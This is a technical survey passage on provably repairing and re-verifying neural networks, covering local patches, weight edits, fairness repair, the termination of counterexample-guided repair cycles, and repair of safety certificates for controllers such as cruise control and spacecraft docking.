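The faulty images came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point. The repaired images therefore account for all of REASSURE's gain. Its patches did no measurable harm, but they also did not help the network classify similar digits. A local repair avoids spillover to other inputs, which can damage correct predictions but can also correct faulty ones.

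The patches also make the network larger. In a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Each patch added about 66 parameters, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 to a network that started with about 3,000.

### Repairs that keep the architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that changes the weights without adding a patch or a second copy. APRNN edits the weights of one layer and the constants (biases) of that layer and all later ones. It also constrains each unit to stay active or inactive at the inputs under repair, which makes the problem linear.

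In APRNN's example, the network computes 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5 for negative inputs. Its outputs at −1.5 and −0.5 are 0.25 and −0.25, but they should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The repaired function, 0.5·ReLU(−0.4x) − 0.2, outputs 0.1 and −0.1 at these inputs. The ReLU unit stays active between the two inputs, so the function is a straight line there and its outputs stay within the bounds over the whole interval. APRNN's extra constraints are sufficient but not necessary, so it may fail to find a repair that exists.

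APRNN describes a region by its corners, which limits the regions it can handle. A box-shaped region has 32 corners for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) instead compute bounds on the output as a function of the new weights, then choose weights for which the bounds satisfy the rule. They used this method to repair networks that violated properties from the verification competition, and to make image classifiers and a language model that judges sentiment robust to small changes.

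Two more methods from the same group apply to newer kinds of networks and rules. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) shows how to guarantee the right class for a list of images. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) shows how to constrain a network's gradients instead of its outputs. Monotonicity is one such constraint, since it requires the gradient with respect to a given feature never to be negative.

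### Provable fairness repair

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method, ProF, which is designed for individual fairness. An engineer supplies a list of people, and the repaired network must make the same decision about each person even if their gender, race or age is changed.

ProF first trains the earlier layers so that each person's versions produce similar features. It then bounds the remaining differences and computes the smallest change to the final layer that makes each person's versions either all score zero or more or all score below zero. Either decision is acceptable, so the optimization needs a binary variable for each person, which makes it a mixed-integer program. The number of binary variables depends on the number of people on the list, not on the size of the network. ProF uses linear bounds because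 interval bounds are looser and would make the repair larger than necessary.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with 100 listed people in each case. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. GRFT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, offers no proof.

| | Original | GRFT | ProF |
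|---|---|---|---|
| Listed people treated unfairly | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| People in the whole dataset treated unfairly | 10.6% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Random inputs treated unfairly | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | – | 3.3 | 2.3 |

A repair took 18 seconds on average. The guarantee covers only the first row, and the other two rows are measurements. After the repair, programs that search for unfair decisions also found only 5% to 16% as many as before on average, depending on the program. But for race in the income dataset, one program still found 74% as many.

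Other current work gives up the proof to handle more kinds of networks and faults. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that provable methods often struggle with larger networks. Their method identifies the units that contribute most to an error and searches for better weights, judging each attempt by its failure rate on sample inputs. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. A network repaired this way needs to be verified again, just as a retrained one does.

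### Why re-verify after a provable fix?

Re-verification adds little if the fix guarantees the exact specification, as a clamp does for the groundwater rule and a monotone constraint does for the shaking rule. Repairs of trained weights usually guarantee less. In the ACAS Xu experiment, for example, 290 errors remained. Only a verifier that covers the whole domain can establish whether the part of the rule that the repair does not guarantee holds.

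A repair can also break another specification. In the simplified ACAS Xu network, Fu and Li repaired violations of a rule about aircraft approaching from the left, then checked the mirror-image rule for aircraft approaching from the right. When PRDNN repaired 20 of the 87 faulty regions, 8% of the regions that had satisfied the second rule no longer did, while with REASSURE all of them still satisfied it.

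Accuracy needs a separate test, because a verifier checks only the stated rules. In the same experiment, PRDNN's repair of all 87 regions satisfied the first rule but lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 85.6%.

Finally, the proof assumes that the software and the arithmetic are correct. Solvers for linear programs work with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of a constraint. The smallest repair often puts an output exactly on the permitted limit, where a tiny violation breaks the rule. An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring a small safety margin. Ma and colleagues checked their repaired networks separately. They tried every version of each listed person or, where there were infinitely many versions, computed the exact range of outputs.

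The example patch that Fu and Li published for the two-unit network above, −½x₁ − ½x₂, is wrong. At (0.2, 0.4), the original output is 0, so the patched output is −0.3, which is below the permitted minimum. This error in the example does not affect their proof of the method, but a verifier would have found it immediately.

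## Does the cycle always end?

The cycle doesn't always end. It is guaranteed to end for linear models and single neurons if the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. Neural networks have no such guarantee, although a small safety margin provides one under idealized conditions. In published experiments, repairs failed because a step ran out of time or retraining could not remove a counterexample, not because the cycle went on forever.

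### Repair as an optimization problem

Boetius and colleagues describe repair as the search for weights θ that

minimize J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for all x ∈ X.

The objective J can be the training loss or the distance from the original weights, and s is, as before, negative only for forbidden outputs. Each of the infinitely many inputs in X adds a constraint, so the cycle instead solves a series of problems with finitely many constraints. In each round, the fix minimizes J subject only to the constraints at the stored counterexamples. The verifier then looks for the input with the lowest value of s. If that value is negative, the cycle stores the input as a new counterexample.

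If the cycle ends and each fix finds a true minimum, the final weights minimize J under some of the constraints and also satisfy the rest. No weights that satisfy the whole specification can then give a lower J. Retraining usually doesn't find a true minimum, so a retrained model that passes the check satisfies the specification, but another model that satisfies it may have a lower J.

### Models for which the cycle must end

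The cycle ends if the model is a linear regression, the domain has flat sides, and the rule sets a linear limit on the output. A linear function on such a domain takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample can always be chosen at a corner. Once a fix satisfies the rule at a corner, that corner cannot be a counterexample again. The cycle therefore needs at most one fix per corner, although a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners.

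Boetius and colleagues extend the proof to single ReLU and sigmoid neurons on a box. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output only rises or only falls. From any worst point, one can therefore reach a corner of the box by moving each input in turn to one end of its range, without reducing the violation.

The proof does not apply to a network with several units, because the network's worst point can be anywhere inside the domain and can move whenever the weights change.

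### How the cycle can run forever

With an unbounded input domain, the cycle can run forever as the counterexamples grow towards infinity. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a network with two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real x. Repair minimises ReLU(−θ), which is zero whenever θ is zero or more. At θ = 1, the input x = 1 is a worst counterexample because both outputs are zero. Raising θ to 2 fixes it, but then x = 2 fails, and so on. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the specification everywhere, with an objective value of 1. The cycle never reaches this solution because a large enough θ always satisfies the stored counterexamples with an objective value of zero.

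In their 2023 analysis, Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the cycle always ends for neural networks on bounded domains, which is the usual case. The question still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the cycle has no general guarantee of ending, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 analysis for the same point.

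A small example, which is not in any of these papers, suggests that no general guarantee is possible. Take the network

f_θ(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − θ) for x in [0, 2],

with the rule f_θ(x) ≥ 0. The repair starts from θ = 2 and may change only θ, by as little as possible. The output falls until x = θ and rises after that, so its lowest value is 1 − θ, and the rule holds once θ is at most 1.

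The first counterexample is x = 2, with an output of −1. The smallest change that fixes it lowers θ to 5/3. The worst input is then x = 5/3, with an output of −2/3, and the next fix lowers θ to 13/9. Each fix covers a third of the remaining distance to 1, so θ never reaches it and the cycle never ends, even though the domain is bounded and the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. Boetius and colleagues left open whether this can happen when repairs may change all the weights. The same sequence should occur in that case if the repair penalizes changes to the other weights heavily enough.

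Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which can keep the cycle from ending even for a linear model. In an example from Boetius and colleagues, the model is θ − x for x in [0, 1], its output must not be negative, and each fix minimises |θ|. The solution is θ = 1. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6. The fix sets θ to 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, where the Nth value is ½ − 1/(N + 2). These are all real counterexamples, but θ only approaches ½ and never reaches 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation would return x = 1 first, and the cycle would end after one fix.

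This sequence is extremely unlucky. If the verifier picked violating inputs at random, the expected distance between θ and 1 would halve each round, falling below one millionth after 20 rounds but never reaching zero.

### Tolerances and margins

The same cycle appeared much earlier in optimization theory. *Infinitely constrained optimization problems* (Blankenship and Falk, 1976) proves that it converges if the functions are continuous and the sets of variables and constraints are closed and bounded. Convergence only means getting ever closer to a solution, as θ does in the ReLU example, so the cycle may never end.

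Accepting a small violation V is enough to make the cycle end. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, assume that the variables, here the weights, stay within a ball of radius R. They also assume that moving the weights by a distance d changes any constraint by at most G·d. Compare the weights from two rounds. The earlier weights broke the rule at their counterexample by more than V, while the later weights satisfy it there, so the two must be more than V/G apart. Only finitely many points that far apart fit inside the ball, and the cycle ends within

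(RG/V + 1)ⁿ

rounds, where n is the number of weights. The proof does not need convexity, so it also covers neural networks with bounded weights and inputs. It does need a verifier that finds the worst violation and fixes that satisfy every stored counterexample. In the ReLU example, a tolerance of 0.001 ends the cycle after 18 fixes.

The resulting model may still break the rule by up to V. To avoid this, the engineer can require each fix to satisfy the stored constraints with a margin ε, and stop only when the verifier proves the original rule. The argument about distances then works with ε in place of V for any counterexample, not just the worst. With a margin of 0.1, the model θ − x needs at most ten fixes, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, because each fix raises θ by more than 0.1. The ReLU example needs six. In *Deterministic Global Optimization of Semi-Infinite Programs*,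 Mitsos uses tightened constraints of this kind and proves, without assuming convexity, that the method ends.

A margin can make a repair slightly larger than necessary, since θ may end up as high as 1.1 instead of 1. It can also rule out every model if the specification is only just satisfiable.

The bound is too large to be useful in practice. For the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network, it would have more than 13,500 digits even if RG/V were only 10. Mutapcic and Boyd say the actual number of rounds is typically far smaller. Their design for an array of 40 antennas took 20 rounds, but that problem was convex, so a solver could carry out each step reliably.

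Fixing a neural network is harder. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) replaces each constraint with a linear approximation around the current weights, because exact methods would be impractical for a network with about 180,000 parameters. This approximation can exclude valid solutions, which it would never do in a convex problem, so the method is not guaranteed to converge.

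### The counting argument

The cycle seems guaranteed to end because computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so a model has only finitely many possible weight settings. If every fix satisfies all the stored counterexamples, weights that fail on a new counterexample can never return in a later round, so each round rules out at least one setting. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) states this guarantee for program synthesis with finitely many candidate programs and notes that it can fail when there are infinitely many.

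A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible weight settings. Counting inputs gives a tighter bound on the number of rounds, because a stored input cannot be a counterexample twice. ACAS Xu has five 32-bit inputs, which allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, still far too many for the bound to be useful.

The argument also fails if a fix undoes an earlier one. Retraining can do this. Pulina and Tacchella could no longer prove some of their earlier bounds after retraining. Kresse and colleagues avoid the problem for controllers with finitely many possible settings by keeping the constraints from all earlier repairs.

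### Worst or any counterexample?

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the theoretical advantage of worst counterexamples matters in practice. They ran the same verifier in two modes, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that continued until it found the worst. Each of the 50 digit repairs had to make a network robust around 25 images, and the 34 ACAS Xu repairs concerned the "clear of conflict" property from the SpecRepair tests. The table includes percentages from the slides they published with the paper, and ties and failures account for the rest.

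| | Handwritten digits | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Less time with any counterexample | 86% | 97% |
| Less time with the worst counterexample | 6% | 0% |
| Fewer rounds with any counterexample | 20% | 18% |
| Fewer rounds with the worst counterexample | 56% | 79% |
| Successful repairs with any counterexample | 50 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Successful repairs with the worst counterexample | 48 of 50 | 28 of 34 |

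Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took so long that the whole repair was usually slower. All eight failures occurred because the repair reached the three-hour time limit. No repair in either mode took an unusually large number of rounds, so the unlucky sequences described in the theory did not appear. One reason may be that the fixes had to satisfy each constraint with a margin of 0.0001. The repaired networks were about equally accurate in both modes.

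Falsifiers saved more time on the digits than on ACAS Xu. On the digits, a gradient-based attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and some of them had larger violations. Running this attack first and then the verifier was the fastest method in 70% of the digit repairs, compared with 26% for the verifier alone. On ACAS Xu, the same attack generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier there, but it reduced the total time less than that speedup would suggest, because it sometimes led to extra rounds or to networks that took longer to verify.

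For linear models, the theory led to a better algorithm. Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 linear models from database indexes. These models have only one input, the key, so the worst violation of each property is at one of two endpoints. Checking both endpoints replaces infinitely many constraints with a finite list, and a quadratic program then finds the best model without a cycle. The table gives the share of models that satisfied the specification afterwards, for two limits on position error.

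| Method | Error at most 100 | Error at most 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |

Ouroboros could run for only five rounds and SpecRepair for only two, which may explain part of the difference. The quadratic program finds a solution whenever one exists, apart from a small margin for rounding errors. The other 28% of models at the tighter limit therefore failed because no straight line fits within that limit.

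### When no model satisfies the specification

A few inputs can be enough to prove that a specification is impossible. Suppose an index holds the keys 0, 8, 9 and 10 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a linear model f must predict each position to within 0.4. Then f(0) is at least −0.4 and f(10) is at least 2.6. Because f is linear, f(8) lies four fifths of the way from f(0) to f(10), so it is at least 2.0. But the specification requires f(8) to be at most 1.4, so no linear model can satisfy it.

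The same reasoning applies to any model. If no weights satisfy the constraints at the stored counterexamples, none satisfy the whole specification. Under Mutapcic and Boyd's assumptions, if the specification is impossible, the cycle must eventually store a set of counterexamples whose constraints no weights satisfy. If the constraints also vary continuously, every setting of the weights violates an impossible specification by at least some fixed amount. The bound on the number of rounds then applies with that amount as V.

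The fixing step can recognize the conflict only if it can prove that no solution exists. Solvers for linear and quadratic programs can do this, but retraining can't, because it may fail to find a solution that exists. *CARE*, the tool in *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), searches for new weights for the most influential tenth of the hidden units. If the result still fails verification, the tool returns "Not able to repair the network!", and the engineer still doesn't know whether a repair exists.

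A team that relies on retraining has to look for indirect signs that the cycle may not end. The violations may stop shrinking no matter how heavily the team weights the penalty, or fixing one counterexample may repeatedly bring back another. The team can then try to fit only the few counterexamples that seem to conflict, or train a larger network on them.

It also helps to look for a trivial model that obeys the rules. A model that always gives a score of −1 obeys Kumar's four rules, so any difficulty in meeting them must come from the demand for accuracy or from the form of the model.

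Restrictions on the fix can also make repair impossible. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method that repairs a controller only within a chosen region. If the region is too small, there may be no repair, and if it is too large, the computation may run out of time.

### How hard is it to find a repair?

Wurm asks whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy a given rule. Like the program-synthesis formula, this question has the form "there exist weights such that, for all inputs, the rule holds". Verification involves only the "for all" part.

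If the new weights must come from a finite grid of values, the problem is in the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how many times "there exists" and "for all" alternate. NP and co-NP form the first level. The problem may remain hard even for a program that could get an instant answer to every verification question, because the program would still have to search for the weights.

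Wurm's result is an upper limit on how hard repair is. He conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems on that level. But repair is at least as hard as verification, because when k = 0 the question is whether the existing network satisfies the rule.

If the weights can be any real numbers, Wurm can only place the problem in a class that is probably larger, because unknown weights in different layers multiply each other. Many repair tools search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. Rounding may make a solution break the rule, so the verifier has to check the rounded weights.

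### Practical stopping rules

Since nobody can predict how many rounds a neural network will need, engineers set limits on time or rounds. Boetius and colleagues allowed three hours for each of the larger networks and one hour for the smaller ones. Reaching the limit proves nothing about the model. The last model isn't necessarily the best, so if the verifier computes worst violations, the engineer can keep the model whose worst violation is smallest.

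The NEOS Guide's *Discretization Methods* gives a standard rule from optimization, which is to stop once every constraint holds to within a fixed tolerance. This proves a slightly weaker version of the specification. For the groundwater rule, a tolerance of 0.02 in the score would guarantee that the predicted probability of spreading never exceeds 50.5% where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.

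If the cycle stops without an acceptable proof, the engineer can use a more flexible model, relax the rule or exclude part of the domain. If the rule is a simple limit on the output, clamping the output makes the cycle unnecessary.

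## How does the workflow change for controllers that act over time?

A controller's output affects its next input, so a specification has to cover sequences of states (trajectories). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes logics that express such specifications with operators like "always" and "eventually". For example, a car must always keep its distance from the car ahead, and a spacecraft must eventually reach its dock. The workflow's steps stay the same, but the verifier has to track the consequences of each action over time, and the fix may have to change an action taken long before the failure.

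### Safe now, but too fast to stop

Kresse and colleagues use a cruise-control benchmark in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. If p is the distance between the cars, c the speed at which the gap is closing and a the strongest possible braking, the car can avoid a collision only if

p > c²/(2a).

The benchmark sets a to 100 m/s², so a car closing at 100 m/s needs more than 50 metres to stop in time. If the car is only 40 metres away, then even with full braking the distance shrinks to 30.5, 22, 14.5, 8 and 2.5 metres over the next five steps, and the cars collide during the sixth. A check that looks one step ahead would pass five times, then fail when it is too late to prevent the collision.

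The states from which failure is unavoidable form the *losing set*. In this benchmark, it consists of all states with p ≤ c²/(2a). Given the losing set, a verifier can go back to checking single steps, because a car that stays outside the set always has a safe action left. But most systems have no such formula, and for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always compute the set exactly.

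### Following all trajectories at once

*Closed-loop reachability* analysis starts from the set of all permitted initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. "Closed-loop" means the computation includes both the controller and the physics of the system it controls. The analysis also has to cover the motion between steps, since a collision could happen then.

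If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If one set also lies entirely inside the previous one, every later state stays inside it, so the system is safe forever.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, for the same reason that bound propagation gives loose bounds. The excess can build up because each set is computed from the one before, so a sound verifier may report a failure that can't happen. An exact check could instead chain one copy of the network per step, but this quickly becomes too slow.

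### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property for all time, although the verifier only has to check it over one step. Let π(x) be the controller's action in state x, and let f(x, π(x)) be the next state. A *barrier certificate* B has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λ·B(x) for every other state x, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

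The system therefore starts with a value of zero or less, and no step can raise the value above zero. All unsafe states have positive values, so the system never reaches them.

For a car that always brakes fully, one barrier certificate is the stopping distance plus a margin of 1 metre, minus the actual distance:

B = c²/(2a) + 1 − p.

When the cars are 60 metres apart and closing at 100 m/s, B is 50 + 1 − 60 = −9. It stays at −9 until the gap stops shrinking at 10 metres.

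A *Lyapunov certificate* V proves that a system settles at a target state x*. If the state moves continuously with velocity f(x), the conditions are

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in the domain.

The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V behaves like energy that drains away until the system comes to rest at x*.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas to prove that a system reaches a goal and stays safe on the way. Its function V is at most β at every initial state and at least α at every unsafe state, with α > β. From any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, each step must lower V by at least ε. V has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the system must eventually reach the goal.

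If the verifier finds a counterexample to one of these conditions, the fix can change the certificate, the controller or both, because a safe controller can still fail the check if the certificate has the wrong shape.

### Training a certificate from counterexamples

In the simplest version of the cycle, the system is fixed and only the certificate changes. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a system with two variables,

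ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y,

where the dots denote rates of change. They looked for a Lyapunov certificate on a circle of radius 100 around the origin, using a small network of the form

V(x, y) = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

Training first found weights that met the conditions at a set of random points. An SMT solver then searched the whole circle and returned a point where V did not fall. This point was added to the training points, and after retraining, the solver found a second counterexample. After another round of training, the solver proved that the third candidate had no counterexamples.

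A hand calculation that is not in the paper illustrates such a counterexample. The weights 1, 0, 0, 1 give V = x² + y², which changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 2y². At the point (10, 2) this rate is +192, so V rises there. The weights 1, 0, 0, 50 give V = x² + 2500y². Its rate of change is −19,800 at (10, 2) and is negative everywhere else in the circle except at the origin.

Even with this V, the proof applies only to starting points in the circle where V is below 10,000. V is at least 10,000 all along the edge, so a trajectory from one of these points would have to raise V to get out. Trajectories from other points in the circle can leave it. From (50, 50), for example, x grows so fast that the system soon leaves the circle, and the conditions don't cover what happens outside.

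Abate and colleagues also added 20 random points around each counterexample. Adding only the counterexample itself tended to produce long runs of counterexamples close to one another. They set a limit of 100 rounds. On four systems with two or three variables, they found certificates for domains with radii from 100 to 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

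Mandal and colleagues trained both networks for a spacecraft that has to dock with another one, flying more slowly the closer it gets. They first trained controllers of several sizes by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of simulated runs. But the share of runs that kept to the speed limit ranged from 5% to 100%, and larger networks were not consistently safer. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, which is too many for a verifier to handle with one copy of the network per step.

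One version of the workflow trains the controller and certificate networks until the loss on the training points is zero, then runs the verifier Marabou on the certificate's conditions. If Marabou finds a counterexample, new training points are sampled around it and both networks are trained again. To make the task easier, the certificate's values at the goal and at unsafe states are fixed by hand, so the condition on unsafe states holds automatically.

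With a certificate trained in full, the cycle succeeded once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each. With the fixed values, all five attempts succeeded after 3 to 10 rounds when the spacecraft started within 2 metres of the dock along each axis. When that limit was raised to 3 metres, two of five attempts succeeded, and at 4 or 5 metres none did.

Chaining controllers extended the method to larger distances. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting points up to 11 metres away along each axis, and the fastest runs took 5.7 hours in total. Each controller network had only 40 hidden units, and each certificate network had only 60.

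The proof guarantees that the spacecraft eventually arrives, but it doesn't guarantee a quick arrival. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, and at that rate V would need ten million steps to fall by 1. The evidence that docking takes about 50 steps comes only from the simulations.

### ReachECO: repairing the action that came too late

A failed reachability analysis can also guide a repair directly, without a certificate. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, does this for controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. These controllers are trained much like neural networks, but the result is a logic circuit. Because the action in each cell is known exactly, the verifier only has to approximate the physics.

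ReachECO repeats the following steps:

1. It computes the reachable states forward in time, as a collection of boxes. A box fails if the controller's action could lead to an unsafe state or into the part of the losing set found so far.
2. For each failing box, it looks for a different action that is safe. If there is none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for actions that stay safe for one step longer. It continues backwards until it finds a safe sequence or reaches the initial states.
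3. It collects the safe sequences from all failures and passes them to a constraint solver, which chooses one action for each cell. Two failures may require opposite actions in the same cell, such as steering left and steering right. ReachECO then goes further back and looks for an earlier way to avoid one of them.
4. It patches the controller and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

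The search can at first find an action that only postpones the failure. In the cruise-control example, full braking from 40 metres is safe for five steps, so a five-step search would accept it. The next forward analysis finds the collision in the sixth step, and ReachECO then moves the braking earlier. If every action from a box leads into the losing set, ReachECO also adds that box to the set, which avoids repeated searches. For starting distances up to 30 metres, this reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. Starting with the exact losing set reduced the time to 3 seconds.

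The patch has the form

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q,

where g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. This resembles the local patches of REASSURE, but there is no transition zone around a patch, so the controller stays exactly the same in all other cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the method:

- *Soundness.* If ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory from the initial set reaches an unsafe state within the stated number of steps, or ever, if the reachable set has stopped growing.
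- *Termination.* ReachECO always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint solution whenever one exists. The counting argument works here because only finitely many controllers exist. ReachECO may drop some older constraints, but it never drops those that begin at an initial state, which is enough to keep it from going round in circles.
- *Relative completeness.* If some choice of actions for the cells would pass the verifier's check, an exhaustive search finds a controller that passes.

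The third theorem is "relative" because it depends on the verifier's approximation, so ReachECO may miss a safe controller that the verifier can't prove safe. Exhaustive search is also rarely practical. With starting distances up to 100 metres, the cruise-control repair had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 possible actions per step give about 285 billion sequences. Kresse and colleagues therefore restricted the search to full braking, which works because braking is always the safest action in this benchmark.

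### What the repairs changed

The table compares repair methods for cruise control with starting distances up to 100 metres. The first four methods used the exact losing set, while the last two used only the fact that a collision is unsafe. The controller's output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Time | States with a changed output | Average change | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 | yes |
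| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 | yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 | yes |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 | not checked |
| ReachECO, full braking only | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 | yes |
| Fine-tuning for distance, ReLU network | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 | no |

The third column counts every change larger than a millionth, so the 96.9% includes many tiny changes. But the average change was also nine times as large as with ReachECO. On average, fine-tuning the ReLU network changed its output no more than ReachECO did, but it changed the output in many more states. REASSURE made the smallest changes, partly because it started from a safer network. The available verifier could not handle the patched network.

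Before the repair, the five cell-based controllers caused a collision in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. Afterwards they caused none, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Unlike the shaking rule in the earthquake study, this rule did not conflict with the training, because the reward already included a large penalty for collisions.

A failed check can be hard to interpret, as in a second benchmark where a car must steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the new controller passed the check. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the possible failure may have been a rare but real danger or a result of the verifier's over-approximation. The 1,000 runs can't settle which, because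 they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. An engineer could investigate by repeating the analysis with tighter bounds before changing the controller.

ReachECO also handled spacecraft docking from much farther away than the 2024 work, with starting points 70 to 120 metres from the dock along each axis. The analysis had to follow more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each, changing no cells in one, 5 in another and 3,309 (less than 0.001% of all cells) in the third. The controller that needed no change still failed in 4.4% of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. The proof covers only the smaller starting region, so these failures do not contradict it.

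### Repair after deployment

A certificate can lose its validity without any change to the controller. If a rockfall blocks part of a mine, for example, a vehicle's old certificate does not count the blocked area as unsafe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* describes a way to restore the proof without starting again. The method draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, it tries three stages in turn:

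1. It keeps the controller and recomputes only the last layer of the certificate. As with the final layer of any network, a linear program can find the new weights.
2. If no such weights exist, it also adjusts the controller inside the box. The amount by which the linear program misses its constraints serves as the training loss.
3. If that fails too, it trains a new controller and a new certificate for the box.

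The linear program checks the conditions on a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. For example, if a certificate can change by at most 5 per metre and every state lies within 0.01 metres of a grid point, a margin of 0.05 is enough. A final check makes sure that the certificate's value can't rise above zero when the system enters or leaves the box.

The experiments added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small benchmarks. The method succeeded in all 20 cases. In 15 of them the first stage was enough, and the repair took between 11 and 86 seconds. The slowest repair took about 15 minutes. Training a new controller and certificate from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three cases. In those three, repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, which gives the reported average of 17.3. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers received 16.2% less reward on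 average than the originals. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a detour around an obstacle can take longer.

Another option is a *shield*, a program that monitors the controller while it runs and overrides unsafe actions. On one benchmark with three new obstacles, the shield needed 573 seconds of computation over 200 runs, and 97% of the runs succeeded. Repairing the controller instead took 96 seconds in total, and all runs succeeded. Repair's advantage depends on the obstacles staying in place. If they change often, a shield avoids computing repairs that are soon out of date.

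### Assumptions about the physics and the number of variables

All of these proofs assume that the equations describe the real system correctly. The cruise-control benchmark allows braking at 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. With realistic brakes, the stopping distance from 100 m/s would be about 500 metres instead of 50, and a controller certified for the benchmark could cause a collision. The repair method for new obstacles also assumes that the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle are known exactly. Engineers can allow for errors by enlarging the unsafe region or the margins, but they first need reliable bounds on those errors.

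The systems are also small. The cruise-control benchmark has two state variables, and the docking and steering benchmarks have four. A grid with 100 values per variable has 100 million points for four variables, but 10²⁴ for the 12 variables that commonly describe a drone's motion. Methods based on boxes avoid a full grid by following only the reachable states, but there can be too many of those as well. Kresse and colleagues consider handling systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge for their method.

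## What has to be checked again after a fix?

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. Retraining usually changes nearly all of them, which leaves the engineer without a proof of any specification, even those that passed in the previous round. Repeating every check is the safe default, but it can take a long time, so researchers have worked out when part of an old proof still holds and how an old proof can speed up a new one.

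### Side effects of fixes

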